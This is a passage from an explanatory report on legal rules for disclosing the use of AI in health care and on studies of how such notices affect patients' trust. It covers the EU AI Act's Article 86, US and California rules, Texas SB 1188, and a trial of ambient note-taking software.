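Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions involving listed high-risk uses of AI. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or rights. Organisations must also tell people when they are subject to a system on the list. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not diagnostic software in general, which the Act mostly regulates as a medical device. Most patients whose scans AI has read would therefore have no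 right to an explanation under Article 86.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in stages from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

US federal rules have mainly given information to clinicians. A rule issued in December 2023 required makers of certified health-record software to give users details, such as the training data and test results, of the predictive tools the makers supply. Two years later, the health department proposed dropping that requirement. As of April 2026, a California bill would similarly require clinics to tell staff, not patients, that staff may override a tool, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026).

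### The clinician's use of the result

Only Article 86 of these rules comes close to ending opacity of use. It entitles a person to a clear account of the AI's role in the decision, but only on request, after the decision, and for the listed uses. SB 1188 requires practitioners to review AI-created records but not to tell patients what the review found. Two Texas doctors could give patients the same notice even if one copies the software's diagnosis and the other reaches a diagnosis first and then checks it against the software. The German eye-clinic experiments suggest that patients would trust these two doctors differently.

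### How notices work in practice

Notices like the Texas ones resemble the bare mentions of AI that lowered trust in experiments. The amount of detail may matter too, as a small study suggests. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a trial run of software that records and writes up visits, with 18 clinicians and 103 patients at a US academic health centre. About 75% of the patients were comfortable with the software. This rose to 82% with basic information, but fell to 55% with details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

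Details such as where their recordings would go may have given patients good reason to object. The figures measure patients' comfort, not their understanding. Software that takes notes also raises different worries from software that looks for cancer.

*Consent All the Way Down* reports that almost no one has measured whether patients understand AI disclosure forms or how often they opt out when they can. As a warning, it cites a 2008 estimate that an average American would have needed about 30 working days a year to read online privacy policies. It suggests that a competent intermediary should judge the tools on patients' behalf, but notes that no such body yet exists in health care.
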